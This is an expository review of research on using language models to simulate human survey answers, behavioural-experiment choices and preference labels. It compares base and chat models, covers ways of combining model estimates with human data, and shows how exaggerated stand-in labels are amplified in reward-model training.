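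If n randomly chosen people answer a question, the expected squared error of the resulting shares is V/n, where

V = Σ H(i) × (1 − H(i)).

A model with a squared error of G is as accurate as r people when G = V/r, so

r = V / G.

For the 50/30/20 population, V is 0.62. The 40/35/25 stand-in has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015, so it is worth about 41 people on this question. The 98/2/0 stand-in is worth fewer than two, and an even guess is worth about 13. A model's answer to a single question may be close by luck, so Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing V by G.

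The first test used 961 questions from seven survey programmes, all but 21 of them from SimBench. The 16 models' estimates were as accurate as random samples of between 6 and 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 the highest at 23. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. Guessing an equal share for every answer was as accurate as a sample of 4.4 people, so Fable's mean squared error was about a fifth as large as that guess's. This gives an idea of how well current models do on survey questions, though the measure differs from SimBench's and the test leaves out SimBench's behavioural tasks.

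Models may have seen the results of older surveys in training. On the 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Fable was worth 345 people, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore collected 250 questions from polls whose fieldwork began between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the models were trained. On these, the models were worth 7 to 49 people. Memorisation may still have mattered despite the higher figures, because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate.

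A recent poll can also repeat an old question. In five weekly reports from one American poll, the best model was worth 75 people on the 38 questions that appeared more than once, but only 28 people on the 208 questions that appeared once. Questions such as presidential approval have a long published history and usually change slowly, so old results probably help the model. The figure of 28 is more relevant to a researcher with a new question.

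Even that average can mislead, because half of Fable's squared error on the older surveys came from the worst tenth of questions. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, Fable was worth only about 17 people. On a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, each of 12 models was worth between 5 and 14 annotators.

Adding more models made little difference because the models made similar mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 people on the older surveys, compared with 23 for Fable alone. When Fable was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

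### Combining models with human answers

A small human sample can make a model's estimate more useful. Bang and colleagues treat a model worth r people as r extra respondents:

estimate = (n × human shares + r × model shares) / (n + r).

Suppose a model's estimates are as accurate as a random sample of 25 people. If 100 people split 55/45 on a question and the model estimates 65/35, weighting the two by sample size gives 57/43. On average over many questions, the combined estimate is as accurate as asking 125 people, provided that the human sample is random and independent of the model. The extra accuracy matters for a sample of 20 people but hardly at all for a sample of 1,000.

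The researcher needs human data from similar questions to estimate r, but the estimate does not have to be exact. On average, any weight up to twice the correct one gives a lower squared error than using the human sample alone, and three times the correct weight raises the error by at most 12.5%. When Bang and colleagues estimated r from other surveys, their estimates were sometimes far too low and at most about twice the true value. Pooling still beat the human sample alone for every combination of model and dataset.

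Researchers can also put real answers to other questions in the prompt. On the weekly polls, Fable was worth 31 people without help. Adding the predictions of 12 other models raised this to 33. Showing Fable real results for three other questions from the same survey raised it to 39, and showing it half the survey raised it to about 50. Results from other polls in the same week barely helped. The gain was greatest when the prompt included a closely related question, such as the favourability rating of another politician.

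The overall result of a poll is especially useful for estimating the views of a group within it. A simple correction is

group estimate = real overall result + (model's group figure − model's overall figure).

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people overall and 70% of Democrats support a policy, but the real overall figure is 50%. Subtracting the 10-point overall error from the prediction for Democrats gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This correction removes any error that affects both predictions equally. For 20 demographic and political groups, it raised Fable's worth from 27 people to 116. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163.

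This arithmetic correction cannot fix a wrong estimate of how the group differs from the population. GPT-6-luna, the weakest of the GPT and Claude models on this task, was worth 11 people after the correction, while using the overall result for every group was worth 15.

With a limited budget, it is still better to ask people every question directly. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking all the questions and combining the answers with Fable's predictions was as informative as 81 interviews per question. Asking 100 people half the questions, and using their answers to help Fable predict the rest, was as informative as 72.

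Prediction-powered inference, a related method, uses human answers to measure a model's average error and subtract it. For example, suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 chatbot replies as unsafe. People then check a random 200 of the 10,000 and label 26% as unsafe, while the model had labeled 32% of the same 200 as unsafe. The model's rate on this sample was 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 24%.

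Because the 200 replies are a random sample, this correction is right on average even if the model is poor. The human labels also show how often and in which direction the model errs, so the same sample can be used to validate the model. A poor model makes the corrected estimate less precise, since its errors vary more from item to item. The correction applies only to the total and leaves the 10,000 individual labels unchanged.

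### What percentages leave out

A model can state accurate percentages for a population and still be poor at predicting its individual members. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four chat models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models either picked one answer for each respondent or stated a probability for every possible answer.

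Having models state probabilities brought their combined results much closer to the real distribution. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which lower is better, was 0.01 to 0.02 with stated probabilities and 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers. But when Chen and colleagues used the most probable answer to predict each individual's answer, the best model was right 59% of the time, which only tied with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, the best model was right 28% of the time and the table 39%.

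The models also exaggerated the importance of demographics. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics about as much when asked for probabilities as when it picked single answers.

Bang and colleagues did obtain accurate group estimates, but their models had more help. The models saw the real overall result and estimated all the groups together, while Chen and colleagues asked about one profile at a time. Bang and colleagues found that asking about a group and the whole population separately made the arithmetic correction less effective. For groups of party supporters, asking separately reduced Fable's worth from 99 people to 65.

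Drawing individual labels at random from the stated percentages gives the right totals for each question but loses how each person's answers are related. If the same 60% of people say yes to two questions and the other 40% say no to both, everyone's two answers match, but separate draws would match only 52% of the time. Asking for the percentage of people who give each combination of answers would preserve the relationship, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations.

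Percentages also don't show why raters answered as they did. A model that predicts a 60/40 split can write an explanation for it, but that explanation is the model's account of the group and may not resemble the reason any member would give. Dillion and colleagues caution that their results cover numerical ratings and may not extend to explanations or open-ended moral reasoning.

In a conversation, each message depends on the ones before it, so simulating a user requires emulation even when a chat model can state the population's opinions accurately.

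## Predicting people's choices in behavioural experiments

In a behavioural experiment, people make a series of choices, and each may depend on what has happened so far. A model standing in for a participant has to use this history, much as a simulated user has to follow a conversation. Two large studies from 2026 compared base and chat models on data from such experiments. Base models predicted people's choices better in most tests, but chat models did better on some simple, one-off decisions.

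### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and how they responded. In one experiment, people pressed one of two keys to show whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist in English. Other experiments involve gambles, memory tests, moral dilemmas and economic games.

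The model reads a transcript, and its score is the negative log-likelihood of each human response given everything before it. This needs no sampling, so temperature settings and sorting errors cannot affect the result.

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They measured the loss from post-training with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores.

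| Post-trained models compared with their base models | Average loss (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Reasoning training | 0.14 |
| Vision training | 0.07 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base model predicted people's choices better than the chat model in almost every direct comparison, and the gap grew with each Qwen generation. Because the base models kept improving, newer chat models don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did. They may have improved more slowly than their base models. Qwen2.5 72B was the best predictor overall, because the later Qwen generations have no published base model that large.

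Post-training reduced accuracy in every type of experiment, most of all in those on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. On reasoning tasks, people rely on shortcuts and make predictable mistakes. A base model may reproduce these, and training it to give correct answers may remove them.

### The size of the effect

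By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, so all these losses are small for a single response. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen response from the base model's results had the better score about 53% of the time.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model Centaur specifically to predict people's choices reduced the average negative log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.44, a d of 0.20. Assuming natural logarithms, this raised the typical probability given to a person's actual choice from about 56% to 64%. On the same scale, the d of 0.11 for instruction tuning would lower it from 56% to about 52%. This conversion is rough because scores vary by different amounts in different experiments, but it suggests that instruction tuning lowers the probability by about half as much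 as specialised training raises it.

The difference between the base and chat models matters more for simulating a whole session than for predicting one answer, because small losses add up over many choices. A d of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 in log probability per choice. Over 100 choices, the base model would give the person's sequence roughly 2,000 times the probability that the chat model gives it.

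### More than lost randomness

Post-training might simply make a model too confident in the right answer. The table shows how three models would score if 60% of people chose A and 40% chose B.

| Model's probabilities for A / B | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy of its likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 (matches people) | 0.67 | 60% |
| 90 / 10 (too confident) | 0.98 | 60% |
| 40 / 60 (wrong way round) | 0.75 | 40% |

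The second model gets a poor likelihood score because it is overconfident, but its accuracy doesn't change because A is still its most likely answer. Its raw agreement with a random person would even rise from 52% to 58%.

Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of choices. Accuracy fell for every kind of post-training, in all three families and at every size. It would have held steady or risen if post-training only removed randomness, so post-training must also change which answer the model gives the highest probability. A higher sampling temperature cannot correct that. The check doesn't show how much of the total loss comes from overconfidence and how much from these changed predictions.

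### Games with many rounds

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 matched pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which may lose value with each round.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality to a buyer over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can deal with someone else instead.
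- The repeated matrix games consist of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The participants' opponents were language models or followed strategies taken from one. In the first three games, participants did not know this. In the matrix games, they knew only that they might face a machine.

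For each decision, Shapira and colleagues read the model's token probabilities for the valid choices, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and people's decisions. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

| | Base model wins | Chat model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
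| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Testing 120 pairs of base and chat models on four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues counted only 235. They left out a comparison if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid choices, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, the base models still won 380 to 100. The comparisons are not independent, since all the models had to predict the same human decisions and 32 of the pairs were Qwen models.

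Even the highest correlation in bargaining was only 0.45, which corresponds to explaining about 20% of the variation in people's decisions. Some chat models did much worse. The correlation was 0.35 for the Llama 3 70B base model but −0.36 for its chat version, so the chat model tended to give higher chances of acceptance to the offers that people rejected. Extra confidence alone would not normally reverse a correlation, so this result supports the accuracy check on Psych-201.

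The base models' lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In SimBench, by contrast, larger chat models overtook their base versions when stating percentages for a whole group.

### Where chat models predict better

Chat models won more comparisons than base models in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, though only the bargaining result was clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 comparisons to 4 in bargaining, 31 to 8 in persuasion and 56 to 1 in negotiation. Shapira and colleagues could not test the first rounds of the matrix games separately because those rounds contain only two distinct situations.

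Chat models also predicted decisions that people make only once better than base models did. The one-shot test used 2,416 matrix games with about 93,000 human decisions, and chat models were more accurate on all 12 types of game. The lottery test used 1,001 choices between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7, with a small prize for losing either gamble.

For the one-shot games, the paper's appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, base or chat. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rule that at least one model in each pair must reach a correlation of 0.3. If the listed figures are right, neither type of model predicted these games well, and the 57-to-14 result is little help in choosing between them.

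Whether base or chat models better predict people's choices in simple lotteries depends on the model family. According to the same appendix, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs, the chat model in 8, and 3 were tied. Qwen2 72B, for example, scored 0.81 as a base model and 0.72 as a chat model. In most other families the chat models were well ahead. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.57 as a base model and 0.77 as a chat model.

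A model can also win such a comparison without matching people closely. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) tested language models on a one-shot game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 units of money and receives a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Nearly all the advanced methods failed to reproduce the distribution of human requests.

### What people approve of and what they do

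Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversals to a "normative bias", meaning that preference training pulls models towards behaviour that people endorse. This bias helps prediction when people act roughly as theory recommends, as they may in a simple one-off decision, but hurts it in a long game, where people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them. Preference collapse could make this worse by suppressing less common behaviour.

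As evidence, Shapira and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for the chat models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. Shapira and colleagues also argue that post-training cannot simply have damaged the models' knowledge of human behaviour, because chat models would then have done worse everywhere.

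"Normative" can mean what game theory prescribes or what people approve of, and this evidence combines the two. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but a labeller who values fairness would presumably prefer cooperation. The chat models won 57 to 14 on this type of game too. This suggests that they are close to equilibrium more because they have learned textbook solutions, perhaps from training on reasoning problems, than because they predict what labellers approve of.

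Another possibility is that base models, which learned to continue documents in the way they began, are better at picking up one player's habits from earlier choices. A first round or a one-shot game has no earlier choices, so this explanation also predicts the reversals. Earlier choices helped the model Centaur. In *Centaur*, the preprint that introduced it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tested the model on two sets of simple choices with and without each participant's earlier responses. Without those responses, Centaur only matched conventional psychological models.

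Shapira and colleagues do not establish which aspect of multi-round play favours base models. One could test this directly by adding a person's choices in other one-shot games to the prompt. If base models then predicted choices better than chat models, their use of history would be the better explanation for their advantage in multi-round games.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Psych-201 includes both the one-shot games and the repeated matrix games that Shapira and colleagues used. Yet Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced accuracy across all types of experiment, including economic games. They report averages for each type, so chat models could still have been more accurate than base models on the one-shot games.

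The scoring may explain part of the difference. Correlation measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's choices but, unlike likelihood, does not measure whether the probabilities are the right size. If 40%, 50% and 60% of people choose A in three problems, a model that predicts 10%, 50% and 90% has a perfect correlation but a lower likelihood than a model that predicts the actual shares.

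| Model's probabilities for A in the three problems | Correlation | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 50 / 60 (matches people) | 1 | 0.68 |
| 5 / 50 / 95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 52 / 50 / 48 | −1 | 0.70 |

The model that predicts 5/50/95 has a perfect correlation but the worst likelihood. The last model gets the order backwards but comes close to the best possible likelihood because its probabilities are never far from the real shares. A chat model that orders simple choices well but is overconfident could therefore score better on correlation and worse on likelihood.

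This can't be the whole explanation, since post-trained models were also less accurate on Psych-201, and overconfidence doesn't lower accuracy. Binz and colleagues also included everything a participant had done earlier in the session in their prompts, while Shapira and colleagues presented each one-shot game by itself and compared the prediction with the combined choices of many people. Scoring the same one-shot games with both measures, with and without the participant's history, would separate these causes.

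Correlation is enough if a stand-in rater is used to find which items people are more likely to reject, but likelihood is a better measure if the simulated choices need to have realistic proportions.

### Prompts that base models can follow

Shapira and colleagues ended their standard prompt with an unfinished data record that stopped just before the value of the "decision" field, which makes a valid choice the natural next word. When they ended the prompt with just "Answer:" or "I" instead, the probability that base models assigned to valid choices fell from about 90% to below 10%.

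Rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 100% can hide how little probability the model gave them in total. If a model gives 6% to "accept", 2% to "reject" and 92% to other words, the rescaled prediction is a 75% chance of acceptance. Anyone using a base model this way should check the total probability of the valid answers before trusting the proportions.

The rest of the prompt's wording mattered much less. Of the 14 prompts that Shapira and colleagues tried, 10 gave enough usable answers in bargaining and negotiation. With these, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They stayed far ahead when the prompt described the player as selfish, fair-minded or acting on gut feeling, and when it asked the model to predict what a participant had decided.

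Formatting does not explain the chat models' losses either. In the main comparison, chat models received their usual chat formatting and base models received plain text. Base models won by about 5 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received chat formatting. Binz and colleagues used plain transcripts for every model because chat formatting made the chat models' predictions worse, especially in the Qwen3 family.

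### Predicting a particular person

Persona prompting can change a simulated group's answers, but a stand-in for one person has to predict that person's choices. Binz and colleagues tested whether personas improve such predictions by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's real age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on prediction was practically zero for both base and chat models (d = −0.02 to 0.02). It remained negligible in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

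Personal details could still be useful in other settings. The transcript here already contained the person's earlier choices, which may predict the next choice better than age or education does. Personal details might still help predict someone's first few responses, which the averages don't show separately.

Much richer descriptions have had mixed results. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier project built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted further answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones. The 2025 study tested twins of the same people on a wider range of tasks and found that they largely failed to reproduce the individuals' responses.

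As in the opinion surveys, a model can be accurate on average by predicting what most people do. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from text the person had written. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 made the most convincing individual predictions, but only for some traits.

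A person's behaviour on another task may predict their choices better than a description of them does. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict a person's choices in one experiment from the same person's choices in a different one. A stand-in for a particular annotator could similarly predict new labels from those the annotator has already given.

### Training on human choices

Centaur shows that further training can also make a model more like people. Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training used the same kind of loss as pretraining but applied it only to the human responses, so it did not train the model to write instructions.

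Centaur improved on its base model by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 experiments that were not part of its training. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it is probably larger than the typical loss from instruction tuning. Ordinary post-training therefore harms prediction because of its goal, not because it is further training.

General-purpose training did not have the same benefit. The 2024 preprint compared Centaur with versions of Llama trained to follow instructions, role-play or reason, and none of them predicted people better than the base model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found the same pattern in smaller models. In one experiment on repeated gambles, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model had a negative log-likelihood of 0.61 (lower is better). A model trained on Psych-101 scored 0.48, and one with general instruction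 training scored 0.64. A model trained on other behavioural data scored 7.18, so the choice of human data matters too.

The training goal also matters for written responses. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared several ways to make chat models respond more like people. Supervised training on human responses made the models' text harder to distinguish from human writing and brought its length and variety closer to human levels. Preference training that favoured human responses over the model's own had smaller and less consistent effects. This method rewards a model for preferring human examples but doesn't require it to match how often people give each kind of response.

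*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models underestimate the variety of human responses, while models trained on behavioural data often do worse at predicting individuals. Training on more diverse data improved both.

A stand-in must also generate its own behaviour, without a real person's previous choices to guide it. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a whole session of a slot-machine task using its own earlier choices, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, its simulated players used a similar mixture of learning strategies to human players. These results are encouraging but cover only a few tasks. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) test Centaur's simulated behaviour as well as its predictions, and conclude that it is not yet a dependable synthetic participant.

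Other critics question whether Centaur explains human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism. This gap matters more for psychology than for a stand-in rater, which only has to respond as people would.

A more relevant concern is whether Centaur follows instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) test whether its success comes from understanding the task or from statistical cues, and they describe its understanding of instructions as a fundamental limitation. Annotation projects often depend on detailed guidelines, and a stand-in that mostly continues familiar patterns might give the same labels after the guidelines change.

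## Labelling preferences and other annotation tasks

Few studies compare base and chat models as preference labellers, although developers were already using both in 2022. In the available evidence, chat models are slightly better at naming the preferred reply, while base models are mostly better when the strength of the preference also matters.

### Labels from a base model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful replies without human labels of harm. People supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and a model supplied 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. The labelling model was usually a base model, prompted with a few worked examples followed by a conversation, one of 16 written principles and two replies marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would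 be more likely to give. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", which a base model can complete with a letter.

Each label consisted of the model's token probabilities for the two letters, so a pair might be labelled 70% A and 30% B. These soft labels led to much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

Bai and colleagues used a chat model only when they wanted written reasoning before the answer, because it reasoned better than the base model. But the model usually picked one response in its reasoning, before it gave the letter for its answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

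This experience suggests that a base model's uncertainty is useful in training, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty matches human disagreement. Bai and colleagues attribute the soft labels' success to good calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time, which is different from 70% of people choosing them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item on which annotators split 60/40. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that gives it a probability of 100% has no calibration error, even though its output reflects none of the disagreement.

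### Imitating a pool of labellers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap way to test training methods before paying people for labels. They created 13 simulated annotators from OpenAI's models by varying the model, the prompt format, the examples and the number of items per request. They also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency.

Before random flips were added to their labels, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed more often, at 68%, but its labels varied too little. A new label from that prompt differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the simulated pool with flips.

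The difference affected training. With human labels, the assistants improved at first as they earned higher scores from the reward model, then got worse as they exploited its errors. The simulated pool reproduced this turning point, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 prompt would wrongly conclude that training could continue for much longer. The simulated pool also ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

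The more realistic labels produced a worse assistant, though. The table shows how often people preferred each assistant's replies to those of an older OpenAI model. All the trained versions used the same reinforcement learning method.

| Source of the preference labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random flips | 43% |

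Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the varied pool for testing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. Their result is a reason to doubt that the most human-like labeller is always best. It doesn't rule out a benefit from realistic disagreement, because much of the variation in their pool was random noise.

### Matched pairs on preference data

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared base and chat models directly on 720 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset, half concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness. The 33 human annotators came from a graduate computer science course. Each pair went to two annotators, who picked the better reply and rated it as slightly or much better.

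The models included three matched pairs from the Llama and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the main test, Dsouza and Kovatchev measured each reply's perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to the model, instead of asking the models a question. They counted the reply with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and used the size of the difference as the strength of its preference.

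Chat models agreed with people more than base models did, but the difference was marginal except for Mistral. Larger models agreed with people more than smaller ones did. The human annotators agreed only moderately on which reply was better (κ = 0.40), while the models agreed with one another far more (κ above 0.8 in every comparison but one).

That exception was between the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.75. Their base versions agreed more closely, even though they came from different developers. Switching to a base model, or combining several, would therefore not have restored human variety here.

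However, perplexity is a poor test of that variety. It gives each reply one fixed score, so it cannot show the range of choices a base model might make when imitating different people. It also measures how predictable a reply is, and a bland reply can be more predictable than a better one. The dataset was almost certainly in the chat models' training data, which may have helped them.

The models also disagreed on different items than the people did. Across the 720 pairs, the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was only about 0.1. But two labels per pair give a very rough measure of how divided people are. If people split 70/30, two of them will agree 58% of the time, so many divided pairs will look unanimous. Even the same annotators disagreed on mostly different items when they rated each reply separately instead of comparing the two (r = 0.2). A perfect simulator might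 therefore not have scored much higher than 0.1.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked chat models, but not base models, for their preferences directly. This worked worse than perplexity. Three models' answers had correlations of 0.2 to 0.25 with the human labels, and the smallest model's answers had no correlation with them.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) ran a later test that is closer to real preference labelling. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The models predicted one person's vote with up to three of that person's earlier votes in the prompt. To give the chat models a fair chance, the researchers tried three prompt formats and reported the best.

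| | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: chat | Negative log-likelihood: base | Negative log-likelihood: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.0% | 44.6% | 1.62 | 4.94 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.0% | 46.3% | 1.47 | 4.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 39.5% | 1.76 | 1.77 |

The chat models were more accurate in two of the three families. But the Gemma and Qwen chat models scored much worse on likelihood because they were badly overconfident. If the log-likelihoods use natural logarithms, Gemma's base model typically gave a person's actual vote a probability of about 20%, while its chat version gave it less than 1%. The Gemma chat model might therefore suit someone who needs only the most likely vote, but the base model is better for soft labels. Llama's two versions scored nearly the same on likelihood, and the chat version was slightly better calibrated.

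No model in the table predicted individual votes well. Chatbot Arena lets people choose either reply, a tie or "both are bad". If the test kept all four options, assigning each a 25% probability would give a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, better than any score in the table.

Post-training hurt accuracy more on other tasks. Sorensen and colleagues made 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, including opinion questions and subjective labelling. Chat models were significantly less accurate in 35 comparisons and more accurate in only 7, two of which involved people's preferences between chatbot replies. Developers train chat models to produce replies that people prefer, so it makes sense that the models would be relatively good at predicting these preferences.

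### Predicting where annotators disagree

Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with repeated sampling on hate speech, emotions in online comments, and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They used chat models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and no base models. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines.

The percentages that models stated were closer to the human split than repeated sampling was in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on the items that divided people most. Repeated sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label. Part of this contrast comes from the sampling prompt, which asked for the most likely human label, so a model that followed it perfectly would give the majority label every time.

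Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which developers had trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. On the items that divided raters most, the reasoning-trained models did better in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Forcing them to think for longer rarely helped. Ordinary chat models usually predicted disagreement better when asked to think step by step, so reasoning itself was not the problem.

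To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary chat model gave more weight to differences between people.

Even the better methods predicted disagreement over chatbot replies poorly. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 items, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23. On the most divided items, between a third and a half of annotators chose the minority label, so guessing 50% every time would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. The best model's average error was 18 points, so the models' estimates added little there, although the comparison favours the guess because nobody would know in advance which items belong in this group.

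Two small models trained on human labels had average errors of 9 and 11 points on these divided items. On the random items, however, their predictions barely correlated with where people disagreed. They may have learned little more than the typical split, which would be enough for a low error on items selected for disagreement.

### What a reward model does with the labels

A stand-in that exaggerates a preference can greatly affect the model trained on its labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, but a stand-in chooses A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the replies is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for people and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the stand-in.

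As in the earlier reward formula, training then multiplies the assistant's odds of producing A instead of B by exp(gap/β). If p is the share of labels that favour A, this factor equals

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

A weaker penalty (a smaller β) therefore makes the stand-in's exaggeration much worse.

| β | Odds multiplied by, 60% preference | Odds multiplied by, 95% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 19 |
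| 0.5 | 2.3 | 361 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 58 | 6 trillion |

If the starting model gives reply A 1% of the time and reply B otherwise, training at β = 0.2 raises A's share to about 7% with the human preference and to more than 99.99% with the stand-in's preference. Even with accurate labels, a model that starts at 50/50 would move to 88/12 at this β rather than to the human split of 60/40.

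These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the label shares exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, a reward model learns from many pairs, and its predictions may be closer to 50% than the labels are. Bai and colleagues also capped their chat model's labels at 60%, which reduces the danger by limiting the implied reward gap to 0.41.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models trained with real human labels. It used HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, in the latter of which four people compared each pair of replies. By its definition, people's preferences diverged on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. In a sample of these cases, it attributed the disagreement partly to length in 44% of those from HelpSteer2 and 38% of those from MultiPref, and partly to errors in the replies in only 24% and 14%. Most of the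 disagreement therefore reflected differences in taste or unclear requests, which a majority vote discards.

Reward models are often trained on the majority label alone. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, a reward model trained this way gave its preferred reply an average probability of 79%. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on every person's label instead, the average fell to 67%. If a single pair had these probabilities, training an assistant at β = 0.2 would multiply its odds of giving the preferred reply over the other by about 750 with majority labels and 35 with everyone's labels.

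However, keeping every label did not teach the reward model which pairs were controversial. Its reward gaps on divided pairs were similar to those on pairs where people agreed. When the researchers used small gaps to identify strongly divided pairs, the results were slightly worse than chance for both kinds of training. A stand-in that copied human disagreement perfectly could have the same problem, because a standard reward model gives each reply only one score.

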